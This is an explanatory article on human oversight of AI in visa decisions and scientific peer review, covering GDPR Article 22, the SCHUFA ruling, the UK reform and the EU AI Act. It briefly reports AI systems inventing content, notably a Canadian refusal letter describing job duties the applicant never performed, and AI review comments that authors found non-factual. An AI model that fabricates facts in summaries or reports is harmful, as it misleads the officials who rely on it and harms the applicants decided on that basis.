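# Human Oversight of AI in Visa Decisions and Scientific Peer Review

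## How visa applications and scientific papers are decided, and where AI enters

Human oversight of AI means that people supervise an AI system and are able to understand, correct, override or stop it, whether or not they decide each case. It matters most when the system contributes to a consequential decision, one that changes a person's legal position or prospects, such as refusing a visa or rejecting a scientific paper. Governments and scientific conferences mostly insist that a person still makes these decisions, but software does a growing share of the surrounding work. Some of that software uses large language models (LLMs), AI systems that read and write text, such as those behind chatbots.

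The two decisions are otherwise quite different. A visa officer exercises a state's power over someone who wants to cross its border, while a reviewer gives a professional opinion on a colleague's work.

### A visa application

AI enters before any official sees the visa application. Governments often hire contractors to take in applications. One of them, VFS Global, uses AI to copy details from passports and hotel bookings into the application form and to compare the documents with the list of requirements, according to ITWeb's *AI tools speed up visa admin as demand rises* (2026). Staff check the results and give the applicant feedback.

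The next steps vary by country. For the common short-stay visa of Europe's Schengen countries, the applicant gives fingerprints and pays a fee. According to UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, the consulate then verifies that the application is admissible, opens a file in a shared database called the Visa Information System, and examines whether the applicant meets the entry conditions and whether they pose a risk of illegal immigration. The European Union's Visa Code, *Regulation (EC) No 810/2009* (2009), sets this order in law. Its articles cover the consulate's competence, then admissibility, risk assessment, consultation with other member states, and the decision.

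Some governments triage visa applications before anyone examines them, sorting them into groups that then receive different amounts or kinds of scrutiny. Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), sorts applications by complexity with rules drawn from its past decisions. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* also describes more routine uses. One system sorts about 4 million emails a year by what the client is asking, and a chatbot answers roughly 80% of the questions it receives with pre-programmed replies.

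Document checks happen next or at the same time. The department is experimenting with machine learning that looks for signs of manipulation in academic records and bank statements. A flag gives a person reason to investigate but is not enough to decide anything on its own.

Then an officer assesses the applicant. Travel Extra's *Ireland Refused 63,000 visa applications over two years* reports that internal guidance directs Irish officers to six months of bank statements and payslips, warns them about tampered passports and large recent cash deposits, and tells them to "trust your instincts". Much of the assessment is judgement about what the applicant will do. Under the Visa Code's *Procedures and Conditions for Issuing Visas*, a consulate refuses a visa if it has reasonable doubts about the applicant's intention to leave before the visa expires, and documents can't prove that intention.

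Ian Hopper, who retired from the US Foreign Service in 2025 after mostly consular postings, explains why automating this part is tempting. There are few possible outcomes (issue, refuse, or send for extra security clearance), and the government holds millions of old applications, along with studies of how past visa holders behaved. An officer in Chennai could compare a 25-year-old bound for a Las Vegas trade show with all similar past applicants. Hopper doubts that a machine can weigh honesty or an unusual life, though the evidence offered is thin: a study of the older model GPT-4 judging war-crimes cases, and three chatbots' answers about their own fitness for the job. AI's current role at this stage is more modest. Canadian officials told reporters in 2026 that their tools generate summaries for officers, so an officer may first learn about an applicant from an AI summary. The Jamaica Gleaner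 (2026) reported that one Canadian refusal letter disclosed the use of generative AI and described job duties the applicant had never performed.

Legislation gives an official the power to decide, and that official answers for its use. In Canada, software may find that an applicant meets a programme's eligibility requirements, but an officer determines whether the person is admissible to the country and makes the final decision, according to a June 2023 ministerial answer recorded on openparliament.ca. Only an officer can refuse. IRCC's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for the minister, adds that the department trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason for refusal, which is an easy mistake to make.

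Schengen states must give refused visa applicants reasons on a standard form, and applicants have a right to appeal. In *Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union linked the statement of reasons to the right to an effective remedy, in cases where a visa was refused because another member state objected. Canada now sends the officer's decision note with most refusals. According to IRCC's *Explaining application refusals*, the practice began in July 2025 for most temporary applications and in May 2026 for most permanent ones. It excludes electronic travel authorisations and humanitarian cases, and IRCC may remove sensitive portions of the notes.

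The applicant can then ask the Federal Court for leave to have a judge review the refusal. More than 28,000 immigration cases reached that court in 2025, against about 6,400 in 2020, according to Global News' *Immigration lawyers say automation is partly driving a massive Federal Court backlog* (2026). The court asks whether the decision was reasonable, and the use of AI does not by itself settle that question, as the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* explains. Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer quoted in Jagannathan's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, says applicants have no formal way to challenge the earlier triage classification.

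### A scientific paper

In peer review, other researchers assess a paper or grant proposal and write reports to advise an editor, chair or funder. The large machine-learning conferences are the clearest example here, because they publish their procedures in detail and have turned to AI sooner than most because of the volume of submissions. Three of them (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) received a total of 17,051 submissions in 2020 and 45,354 in 2025, according to *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026).

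Authors also use AI before they submit a paper. Google's tool splits a draft into sections, sends each to a separate AI reviewer and merges the findings. Authors submitting to ICML and to STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, could run it once before the deadline, and it reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. Over 90% of the authors who answered a survey found it mostly or very helpful. Only 56% at STOC and 65% at ICML rated its comments as mostly or entirely factual, so authors still had to check them. The tool can be helpful despite these errors, since finding one real gap in a proof can outweigh several false alarms.

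After a paper is submitted, organisers check it for faults that justify a desk rejection, which is a rejection without review. *When AI reviews science (2026)* describes automated screening that filters out submissions with obvious problems and passes on the rest. ICLR (2026) used software to find references to publications that do not exist. The software also flagged many genuine references, such as one to a foreign-language paper whose title the authors had translated. So area chairs, the senior researchers who each manage a batch of papers, checked the flags, and then the conference's programme chairs checked them all again. The conference rejected a flagged paper only after at least three people had looked at it, and authors could appeal.

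The remaining papers need reviewers. At ICML (2026), researchers bid on abstracts that interest them, software computes an affinity score between each person and each paper, and the assignment system combines the bids and scores with other constraints. The area chair may replace up to two reviewers per paper without permission. The assignment determines who will judge the paper, much as triage determines how closely an officer will look at a visa file.

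Reviewers then have about a month. NeurIPS (2026) asks them for a written assessment, ratings of quality, clarity, significance and originality, an overall score from 1 to 6, and a statement of their confidence. An LLM can do a rough version of nearly all of this, including explaining the paper, looking for flaws, drafting the report and proposing a score. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) cites a survey in which more than half of researchers reported using AI tools while reviewing. NeurIPS planned an experiment for 2026 in which each reviewer may use one approved LLM on some assigned papers and none on the others.

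Next, the authors reply to the reviews. At NeurIPS, the area chair writes an initial meta-review, a summary judgement on the reviews, so that authors know which objections could change the outcome. The authors answer, the reviewers and chair question them, and then the reviewers and chair confer without them. *AI for Auto-Research (2026)* reports that researchers now use AI, among other tasks, to analyse reviewers' comments, identify the evidence they call for and draft the response.

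The area chair weighs the reviewers' reports and recommends acceptance or rejection, senior area chairs compare recommendations across the batch, and the programme chairs make the final decisions. But the area chair's judgement "largely determines our program", according to NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), and ACM FAccT (2025), a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, likens its area chairs to a journal's acting editors. A NeurIPS area chair may overrule unanimous reviewers, though the justification must be as thorough as a full review.

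AI can also draft the meta-review. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer? (2026)* surveys systems that merge several reviews into one. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews? (2026)* reports a concern that one such tool, MetaWriter, would weaken reviewers' distinctive voices by merging their reviews. ICML lets some reviewers use LLMs but forbids area chairs, who have more power over decisions, to use generative AI in any form.

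### A scale of human involvement

"A human decides" can describe very different arrangements. It helps to put them in order.

| Position | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | Assesses the case and decides |
| Decision support | Sorts, summarises, checks or recommends | Issues the decision |
| Second opinion | Gives its own assessment, with no power to settle the case | Weighs it beside a human assessment and decides |
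| Recommendation a person must approve | Proposes the outcome | Approves or rejects it; nothing happens until then |
| Machine decision with human appeal | Decides | Looks at the case if someone contests the result |
| Machine decision without appeal | Decides | Nothing in the individual case |

Decision support can include a recommendation, so neighbouring positions on the scale overlap. The approval row covers arrangements in which the software proposes an answer and the person's main task is to accept or reject it. An author's own tool is not on the scale because the author does not make the decision.

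At the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, every full-review paper received an AI review in addition to its human reviews. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe the AI reviews as clearly labelled and without a score. ICLR's check for invented references produced recommendations that people had to approve. Jayaram and colleagues go further and propose "AIrXiv", a paper repository with no human stage, which would host only work vetted by an AI agent through rounds of automated review and rebuttal.

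The most important boundary on the scale is between a person who must act before there is a decision and one who can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the first, a gate, from the second, a switch. A human in the loop is a gate because every case needs that person's approval, while a person who has a time window for a veto is a switch. Older scales of automation treat this as one more step, but it is a difference in kind. An appeal is weaker than a veto because it usually comes after the refusal has taken effect, and only if the applicant knows enough to bring one.

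A human approval step can also let every case through. Baum and Laux give the example of someone who must click "approve" on every case and does so without judgement. That person is formally in the loop, but the machine determines the outcomes. One reason people do this is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to overlook problems it fails to flag. Meaningful human involvement therefore requires a person who weighs the case and has the authority, time and information to decide otherwise. Without that, a decision with legal or similarly serious effects is a solely automated decision, the category restricted by Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The last two rows of the table readily fall into this category, and a recommendation that someone approves on reflex may too.

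A single process can also occupy several positions on the scale. Canada's software may settle eligibility in an applicant's favour but may not refuse anyone, so its position depends on the outcome. ICLR used software to find suspect references and left the judgement of scientific merit to reviewers and chairs. A useful description of automation therefore has to specify both the step and the outcome.

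Visa decisions, at least, are likely to become more automated. The law firm Withers' *AI, Immigration And The Data-Driven Border State* (2026) describes the systems of the recent past as sorting cases for caseworkers and suggests that more automatic decision-making could follow.

### Where the two cases part

A state's refusal of a visa is coercive because the applicant cannot take the same request to another government. Only Canada, for example, issues Canadian visas. Peer review is a mostly unpaid service that researchers provide to one another, and Verma notes that graduate students and other early-career scholars do much of it. This gives conferences an unusual kind of hold over reviewers. NeurIPS, for example, can punish grossly negligent reviewers by rejecting their own papers.

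Schengen countries must by law give applicants reasons for refusing a visa, but this does little to ensure that the reasons are good. Paper authors get reasons only by custom and under a venue's own rules, which a conference can rewrite every year, yet they often receive more explanation. ICML requires at least three full reviews and a meta-review for each paper, while a Schengen refusal comes on a standard form. In Canada, the lawyer Jacqueline Bonisteel told the reporters behind the Global News account that refusals now consist largely of "canned lines" that show no engagement with the evidence. The refusals she describes may not be typical, since lawyers see the cases that went badly, and IRCC maintains that officers fully review every refusal.

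Visa decisions and peer review differ most in recourse. NeurIPS area chairs encourage authors whose papers have serious problems to submit the revised work elsewhere. A reviewer at the next venue normally starts afresh; NeurIPS, for example, tells its own reviewers not to look for a paper's earlier reviews. A visa refusal stays with the applicant, and the Irish guidance warns officers that people often obtain replacement documents "to hide previous visa refusals", which implies that the next officer ought to know about them. A wrong rejection may set an author back by months and sometimes lose them a job, but a wrong visa refusal can also count against the applicant the next time.

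## When a decision counts as automated in law

European law may treat a decision as automated even when a person signed it. The most important rule is Article 22 of the GDPR. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour on automated processing alone. A 1995 EU directive extended it beyond the courts, and the present version, in the GDPR, has applied since May 2018.

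### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 protects people from certain decisions "based solely on automated processing", including profiling. Profiling is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, for example to predict their reliability or behaviour. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met. The case has to involve a decision, automated processing has to be the only basis for that decision, and the result has to have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

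The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court reads the word broadly, relying on a recital (an explanatory passage in the preamble) under which a decision "may include a measure". A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or status, such as the loss of a contract or a social benefit. A visa refusal clearly qualifies. The grant of a visa also qualifies on the article's wording, which is not limited to unwelcome decisions. The phrase "similarly significant" is vaguer. The recital's two examples are software that refuses an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

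Although the article is worded as a right, the Court treats it as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. But a solely automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Legal authorisation is the obvious route for a government that issues visas, since a visa is not a contract. The authorising law must protect the applicant, and the Court held that this includes at least the right to have a person intervene, to put their own case and to challenge the decision.

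A stricter rule covers sensitive data such as ethnic origin, health and biometric data used to identify a person. Even where an exception applies, an automated decision may rest on such data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest set out in law. Schengen applicants give fingerprints, so an automated visa system that relied on them would have to meet this rule as well. Article 22 therefore lets a state automate its visa refusals, but only if it legislates for this first.

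### Why a rubber stamp does not help

Regulators hold that a decision can be based "solely" on automated processing under Article 22 even if a human was involved. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board, said in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) that human involvement must be meaningful, not a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Otherwise an organisation could avoid the rule by paying someone to press a button, which would leave the people affected no better off.

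Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop. The regulators ask for more, since a sign-off that is only routine would fail their test. (The duty of human oversight in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is a separate requirement.)

Regulators enforce the article. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, which would be the second-largest penalty yet under the GDPR, according to Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber's software had suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. Complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The French regulator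 CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the suspensions fell under the article because no person took part in them and a blocked driver cannot earn. Uber has appealed, and says that its policies include human reviews.

Because the Dutch authority found no human involvement at all, the case doesn't test the rubber-stamp reading. It is harder to classify decisions by an officer who looks at each file and nearly always agrees with the software. Agreement alone is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, because if the software is right 95% of the time, a conscientious officer will agree with it about that often too. To distinguish careful review from rubber-stamping, a regulator would need evidence such as how long officers spend on each file and whether they disagree when the software is wrong.

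Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) worry in *Humanwashing* about the incentive to include a nominal human in a decision, because the decision then escapes the duties that attach to solely automated ones and outsiders may learn very little about it. The regulators' reading removes this incentive in principle, but an applicant who receives a refusal signed by an officer has no easy way to discover that the officer only signed it.

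### When the score is the decision

The 2023 judgment concerns a related problem, in which software produces an assessment and a different organisation makes the formal decision. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies those scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she said was wrong.

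SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its methods in broad terms, but it refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its partners made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

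The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22. "Decision" is broad enough to cover the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Everyone accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, which met the "solely" condition. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is low, so the Court concluded that the score plays a determining role and significantly affects the person.

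The Court asked whether the score was automated, not whether a bank employee took a meaningful part in refusing the loan. It considered the bank's habits only as evidence of how much the score mattered. So an automated step that in effect settles the result still counts as an automated decision, even if a person acts on it afterwards.

The Court also had a practical reason. If only the bank's refusal counted as an automated decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of the score. The bank could not explain it either, because it generally doesn't have the information. OQ would therefore learn nothing about how the score was calculated, even if both companies complied with the law.

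After the judgment, scoring of this kind is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. Germany had a law about credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it was adequate, partly because it regulated the use of a score and not its production. A government that wants to authorise risk ratings for visas would have to regulate how the ratings are produced as well as how they are used.

The Court set no threshold for how heavily lenders must rely on a score before the scoring counts as an automated decision. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how "strongly" lenders draw on the score.

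### A visa risk rating that officers nearly always follow

Suppose a Schengen consulate uses software that rates each applicant's risk of overstaying, and its officers refuse nearly everyone with a high rating. SCHUFA gives strong grounds for treating the rating itself as a solely automated decision, because it profiles the applicant, no person takes part in calculating it, and it nearly always determines the result. If that is right, the state needs a law that authorises the rating and protects applicants, even though officers sign the refusals.

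This argument relies on an analogy with a credit case, and parts of it are unsettled. The most obvious open question is how closely officers have to follow the rating. The Court considered lenders who followed the score in "almost all cases", and it isn't clear how it would rule on officers who follow 80% of high ratings. It also isn't clear how to treat officers who examine every file independently and agree with the rating. A court could decide that the rating doesn't determine those refusals, because they would have happened without it.

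Part of the reasoning in SCHUFA also depends on two organisations being involved. If one ministry both calculates the rating and refuses the visa, it holds all the information and cannot send the applicant elsewhere for it, so the gap in protection that worried the Court does not arise. A court might then ask only whether the officer's involvement was meaningful, without treating the rating as a separate step, and could still reach the same answer. A rating that a consulate receives from a contractor or another authority is closer to the facts of SCHUFA.

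Many ratings are used for triage and directly affect only how closely an officer looks at a file, as in Canada, which sorts applications by complexity. A European system of this kind might cause an applicant nothing worse than delay, and whether delay is "similarly significant" is debatable. But an officer who spends an hour on a file will find more reasons for refusal than one who spends two minutes. If two otherwise similar applicants face different odds because of their ratings, it is much harder to call the rating a mere preparatory step.

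One way to keep officers from relying on a rating is to hide it whenever the software is unsure, so they have to decide unaided. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examine this approach under UK law, using credit and reoffending risk as examples, and conclude that it carries a serious risk of unlawful discrimination. Software tends to be less certain about groups under-represented in its data, so people in those groups would more often get the slower process and depend on the judgement of whoever handled their case. Sargeant and colleagues think it legally safer to show every prediction and add a warning to the uncertain ones, though they say it is unclear whether this improves decisions in practice.

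### The United Kingdom's reversal

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. This reversed the default, so most solely automated decisions are now lawful if certain safeguards are in place. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought the change into force on 5 February 2026 and left earlier decisions under the old rules.

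The new articles appear in the UK version of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The UK has now put this test in legislation, while in the EU it comes from regulators' guidance. Anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far the decision-maker relied on profiling. Heavy reliance on a risk rating is therefore relevant but not conclusive.

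Under Article 22B, an organisation still cannot fully automate a significant decision based even partly on sensitive data unless the person gives explicit consent, or a contract or the law calls for it and there is a substantial public interest. The article also bans solely automated decisions that depend on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground for processing data. When an organisation does fully automate a significant decision, Article 22C requires it to tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

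A fully automated refusal of a UK visa would be lawful by default unless it used biometric or other sensitive data, in which case the government would need to satisfy Article 22B. The applicant's protection would come mainly after the refusal, so on the scale of human involvement this is a machine decision with human appeal.

Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful human involvement in particular kinds of case and which decisions have a similarly significant effect. The regulations can add to the safeguards but cannot amend Article 22C. This power could help or hurt applicants. Declaring that a caseworker's ten-second look at a recommendation is not meaningful involvement would bring the safeguards into play, while declaring that it is would take those cases outside Articles 22B and 22C. The power is awkward in visa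 cases because the same government writes the regulations and decides the applications.

The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. On 31 March the ICO published draft guidance on the new articles, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), and consulted on it until 29 May. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the ICO planned to finish the guidance in the summer, with a statutory code to follow in 2027 that courts will have to take into account. The guidance appears to be late, since on 13 November the ICO's report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

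The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many who automate recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*. An organisation's belief that a person makes its decisions is therefore weak evidence that this is true, and there is no obvious reason why visa offices would be better at noticing when a decision is solely automated.

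The EU may also loosen its own rule, as the European Commission has proposed changes to Article 22 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. In an interview in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (Vorniceanu, 2026), Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights objects that a company could call automation "necessary" for a contract simply because it had designed its service that way. This matters more to lenders than to consulates, since visas don't depend on the contract exception. *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times) reports that member states have agreed a negotiating position on the data protection changes. Talks cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its own.

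### Does Article 22 reach a rejected paper?

A visa refusal clearly has a legal effect, so the dispute is over whether the decision was solely automated. In peer review, both points are in doubt, and so is whether the GDPR applies. For example, an AI system might review a paper, and the area chair might follow its verdict and recommend rejection.

The GDPR protects personal data, so the conference can argue that the software evaluated a text, often an anonymous one, and not a person. The author can reply that the conference knows whose text it is, and that the GDPR's definition of profiling includes analysis of someone's performance at work. The author seems to have the better argument, since judging a researcher's paper also means judging their work.

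Whether the rejection is solely automated depends on what the chair does. Where an AI review only supplements human ones, as at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a chair who weighs all of them is meaningfully involved, even if the AI review is the most persuasive. That would change if the AI review were the only one, or if the chair adopted its verdict without reading anything else. Under SCHUFA, the AI review could itself be the decision if chairs rejected nearly every paper that the AI judged badly. The ICO's draft would make this easier to argue in the UK, because it defines a decision as a conclusion that may "impact or influence actions taken", according to the law firm Wiggin's *Automated decision making*. Decisions at the proposed AIrXiv repository, which would have no human stage, would plainly be solely automated.

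A rejection probably has no legal effect, because authors generally have no right to a place at a conference and can submit the paper elsewhere. The remaining question is whether the rejection has a similarly significant effect.

There is a reasonable case that rejecting a paper has a significant effect on its author. Publications count heavily when universities and companies hire researchers, and recruitment is one of the GDPR's examples. The test in the ICO's draft is an impact on someone's "circumstances, behaviour, opportunities, or choices" equivalent to a legal effect, and a rejection can certainly deprive an author of opportunities. Being able to resubmit does not necessarily make the effect insignificant, since Uber's temporary suspensions counted as significant although the drivers could later return to work.

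A single rejection of an ordinary paper probably falls outside Article 22. An automated recruitment system that rejects a candidate ends that application, and Uber's suspensions cut off income directly. A rejected paper mostly affects a career through later decisions by people who weigh many other things. SCHUFA's score also worked through someone else's decision, but the banks followed it almost every time. Hiring committees do not follow a conference's rejection in that way, and usually they never hear of it. An author might have a stronger claim if a doctoral degree depended on the paper, and a grant applicant's claim would be stronger still, because refusal withholds money directly.

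Even if Article 22 did apply, a conference could ask authors for explicit consent when they submit. It would then have to offer human intervention and a way to contest the result, and a human chair who reads the authors' reply with an open mind would largely provide both. But the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and authors could reasonably question whether theirs was if every major conference in their field demanded it.

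## What a duty of human oversight requires

Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on what a person does in each case. A duty of human oversight governs how an organisation builds and staffs a system, so that people can notice when it goes wrong and correct it. An organisation can satisfy one rule and break the other. Suppose one consulate lets software refuse visas by itself, while trained supervisors watch the refusal rates, re-examine a sample of files and can shut the software down. That may well be adequate oversight, but Article 22 forbids the automated refusals unless a law authorises them. At a second consulate, an officer studies every file and makes every decision, but nobody has taught the officer to interpret the risk score the software displays. Those decisions are probably not solely automated, yet nobody there is equipped to oversee the software.

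### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many visa tools. It divides the oversight duties between the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market or into service, and the deployer, who uses it. A ministry that builds and uses its own visa software is both provider and deployer.

Article 14 contains the provider's duty. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

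- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a halt.

The article does not oblige anyone to use these abilities on a given file. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context, so either a person who approves every case or a supervisor with a stop button could in principle be enough. The provider is not in breach merely because an officer accepts every recommendation. But if officers could accept a recommended refusal with one click and had to write a page of justification to reject it, it would be hard to argue that the provider had properly enabled them to override the recommendation.

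The item on automation bias aims only at awareness, and an officer who is aware of the bias can still trust a wrong score after a long day.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements overlap with the test for meaningful human involvement, but they do not mention time. The article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. A consulate might therefore give well-trained officers two minutes per file and claim that it had complied. An applicant could reply that an officer with so little time lacks the "necessary support", which seems a fair reading, though the text doesn't settle it.

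Deployers have other duties that could help an applicant or a regulator find out what happened. They must monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk as defined in the Act. They must keep the logs it generates for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Depending on what the system records, these logs could help show whether officers ever disagree with it. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that the provider has not registered in an EU database.

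Deployers must also tell people when they use a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. A visa applicant should therefore learn that software played a part even if an officer made the decision. Article 22 does not require such notice for people whose cases fall outside it. However, a notice that the consulate used AI does not tell the applicant what the software concluded.

### The two-person check

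Only one part of Article 14 requires people to act in individual cases. It covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing features such as their faces with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it.

Recital 73 of the Act, in an extract published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two people who verify a match to be the person operating the system, and automatic log entries may be enough to record both verifications. The two-person check also doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A government can therefore remove Article 14's only case-by-case requirement in a field where a false match could get someone detained.

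This matters more at borders than in visa offices. A visa applicant who gives fingerprints at an appointment is taking an active part, so comparing those prints with a database would not ordinarily count as remote identification.

### Which visa tools are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a stand-alone system high-risk. Point 7 covers migration, asylum and border control, and contains four uses by public authorities or on their behalf:

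- polygraphs and similar tools;
- assessing the risk posed by someone who intends to enter or has entered a member state, including security, health and irregular migration risks;
- helping authorities to examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits and related complaints, including the reliability of evidence;
- detecting, recognising or identifying people, except by verifying travel documents.

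The Commission's draft guidelines explain how it reads the list. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the Commission published them on 19 May 2026, after the Act's deadline of 2 February, and took comments until 23 June. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but it expects national authorities to follow them.

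Adding a human decision-maker does not remove a system from the AI Act's high-risk list. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement in the decision does not change. One example is a tool that analyses applicants' voices during visa interviews and gives the consular officer extra indications of whether they are telling the truth. It is high-risk even though the officer conducts the interview and makes the decision, because officers may rely on it too much. By contrast, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to decisions in which a person is meaningfully involved.

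Contractors are also covered when they act for the state. VFS Global compares documents with a set of requirements, which looks like a completeness check that the Commission would exempt. If a consulate asked a contractor to judge whether bank statements were genuine, the contractor's software would be on the list, as the consulate's own would be.

### The exemption for preparatory tasks

Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a provider may treat a system on the list as exempt from the high-risk category if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects patterns in past decisions and does not replace or influence them without proper human review, or performs a task preparatory to an assessment. The rationale is that such tools do not materially influence the outcome.

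The Commission reads "preparatory" narrowly. Software that shows an officer the relevant legal provisions and internal guidance is preparatory because it gives the same general information whoever the applicant is, but software that recommends an outcome or evaluates the particular case is not. The draft guidelines illustrate this distinction with examples that also appear in the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management*.

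| Visa tool | Classification in the Commission's draft |
|---|---|
| Answers applicants' common questions | Not on the list |
| Files documents in fixed folders | On the list but exempt |
| Checks that a form is complete | On the list but exempt |
| Translates an interview or summarises it neutrally | On the list but exempt |
| Labels documents as more or less useful | High-risk |
| Detects forged documents while an officer assesses eligibility | High-risk |
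| Ranks applicants by predicted risk of overstaying | High-risk |

Forgery detection is easy to misclassify. The fourth use, identifying people, excludes verifying travel documents, but the Commission places this check under the third use when it is part of examining an application.

The exemption never covers profiling, so a tool that evaluates an applicant's personal characteristics or predicts their behaviour is always high-risk, however small its part in the process. Nearly all tools that give individuals an overstay score are therefore high-risk. Providers can't avoid this by dividing the work between components. In the Commission's example, an AI system calculates overstay rates by route and season, and a simple rules engine applies those rates to named travellers. The combination is high-risk, although neither component would be on its own.

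Triage is more clearly covered here than under Article 22, where a court might decide that closer scrutiny or delay is too minor an effect to count. The Commission exempts software that assigns files by public and objective criteria, but only if the software does not determine the procedural track or steer the examination. A European triage system like Canada's would probably not meet that condition if it used AI.

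Summaries are the hardest case to classify. The Commission exempts a neutral summary that doesn't suggest an outcome, but not one that makes credibility assessments, links the applicant's statements to the legal requirements or introduces elements that the applicant never stated. An LLM can introduce such elements by accident, as in the Canadian refusal letter with invented job duties. Classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do, and no provider intends it to invent facts. The draft does not specify whether a summariser that occasionally does so loses its exemption. It is also unclear how neutral a summary can be, because a tool that reduces 60 pages to one has to leave out most of what the applicant submitted.

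The provider first judges whether its system is exempt. It must document its reasons, give them to national authorities on request and register the system. The Commission had proposed dropping registration for exempt systems, but the Parliament and member states kept it in simplified form, the law firm Cooley reports. Registration helps regulators more than applicants, because Article 49 of the Act puts migration systems in a part of the database that the public can't see.

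### Peer review is not on the list

The eight areas of Annex III are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list of uses within these areas is exhaustive, and the Commission can add to it only by a formal legal procedure. The list does not include assessing scientific papers. A conference that let an AI system accept and reject papers would therefore have no duty under Article 14 to provide for human oversight, and its reviewers would have no right under Article 26 to training or support.

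The nearest entries are in education and employment. Point 3 covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, and point 4 covers systems for recruiting or selecting people. A university that used an AI reviewer to grade the papers in a doctoral thesis, or to score job candidates' publications, could bring that software into the high-risk category. The same software reviewing a paper for a conference would be outside that category, because the classification depends on the intended use.

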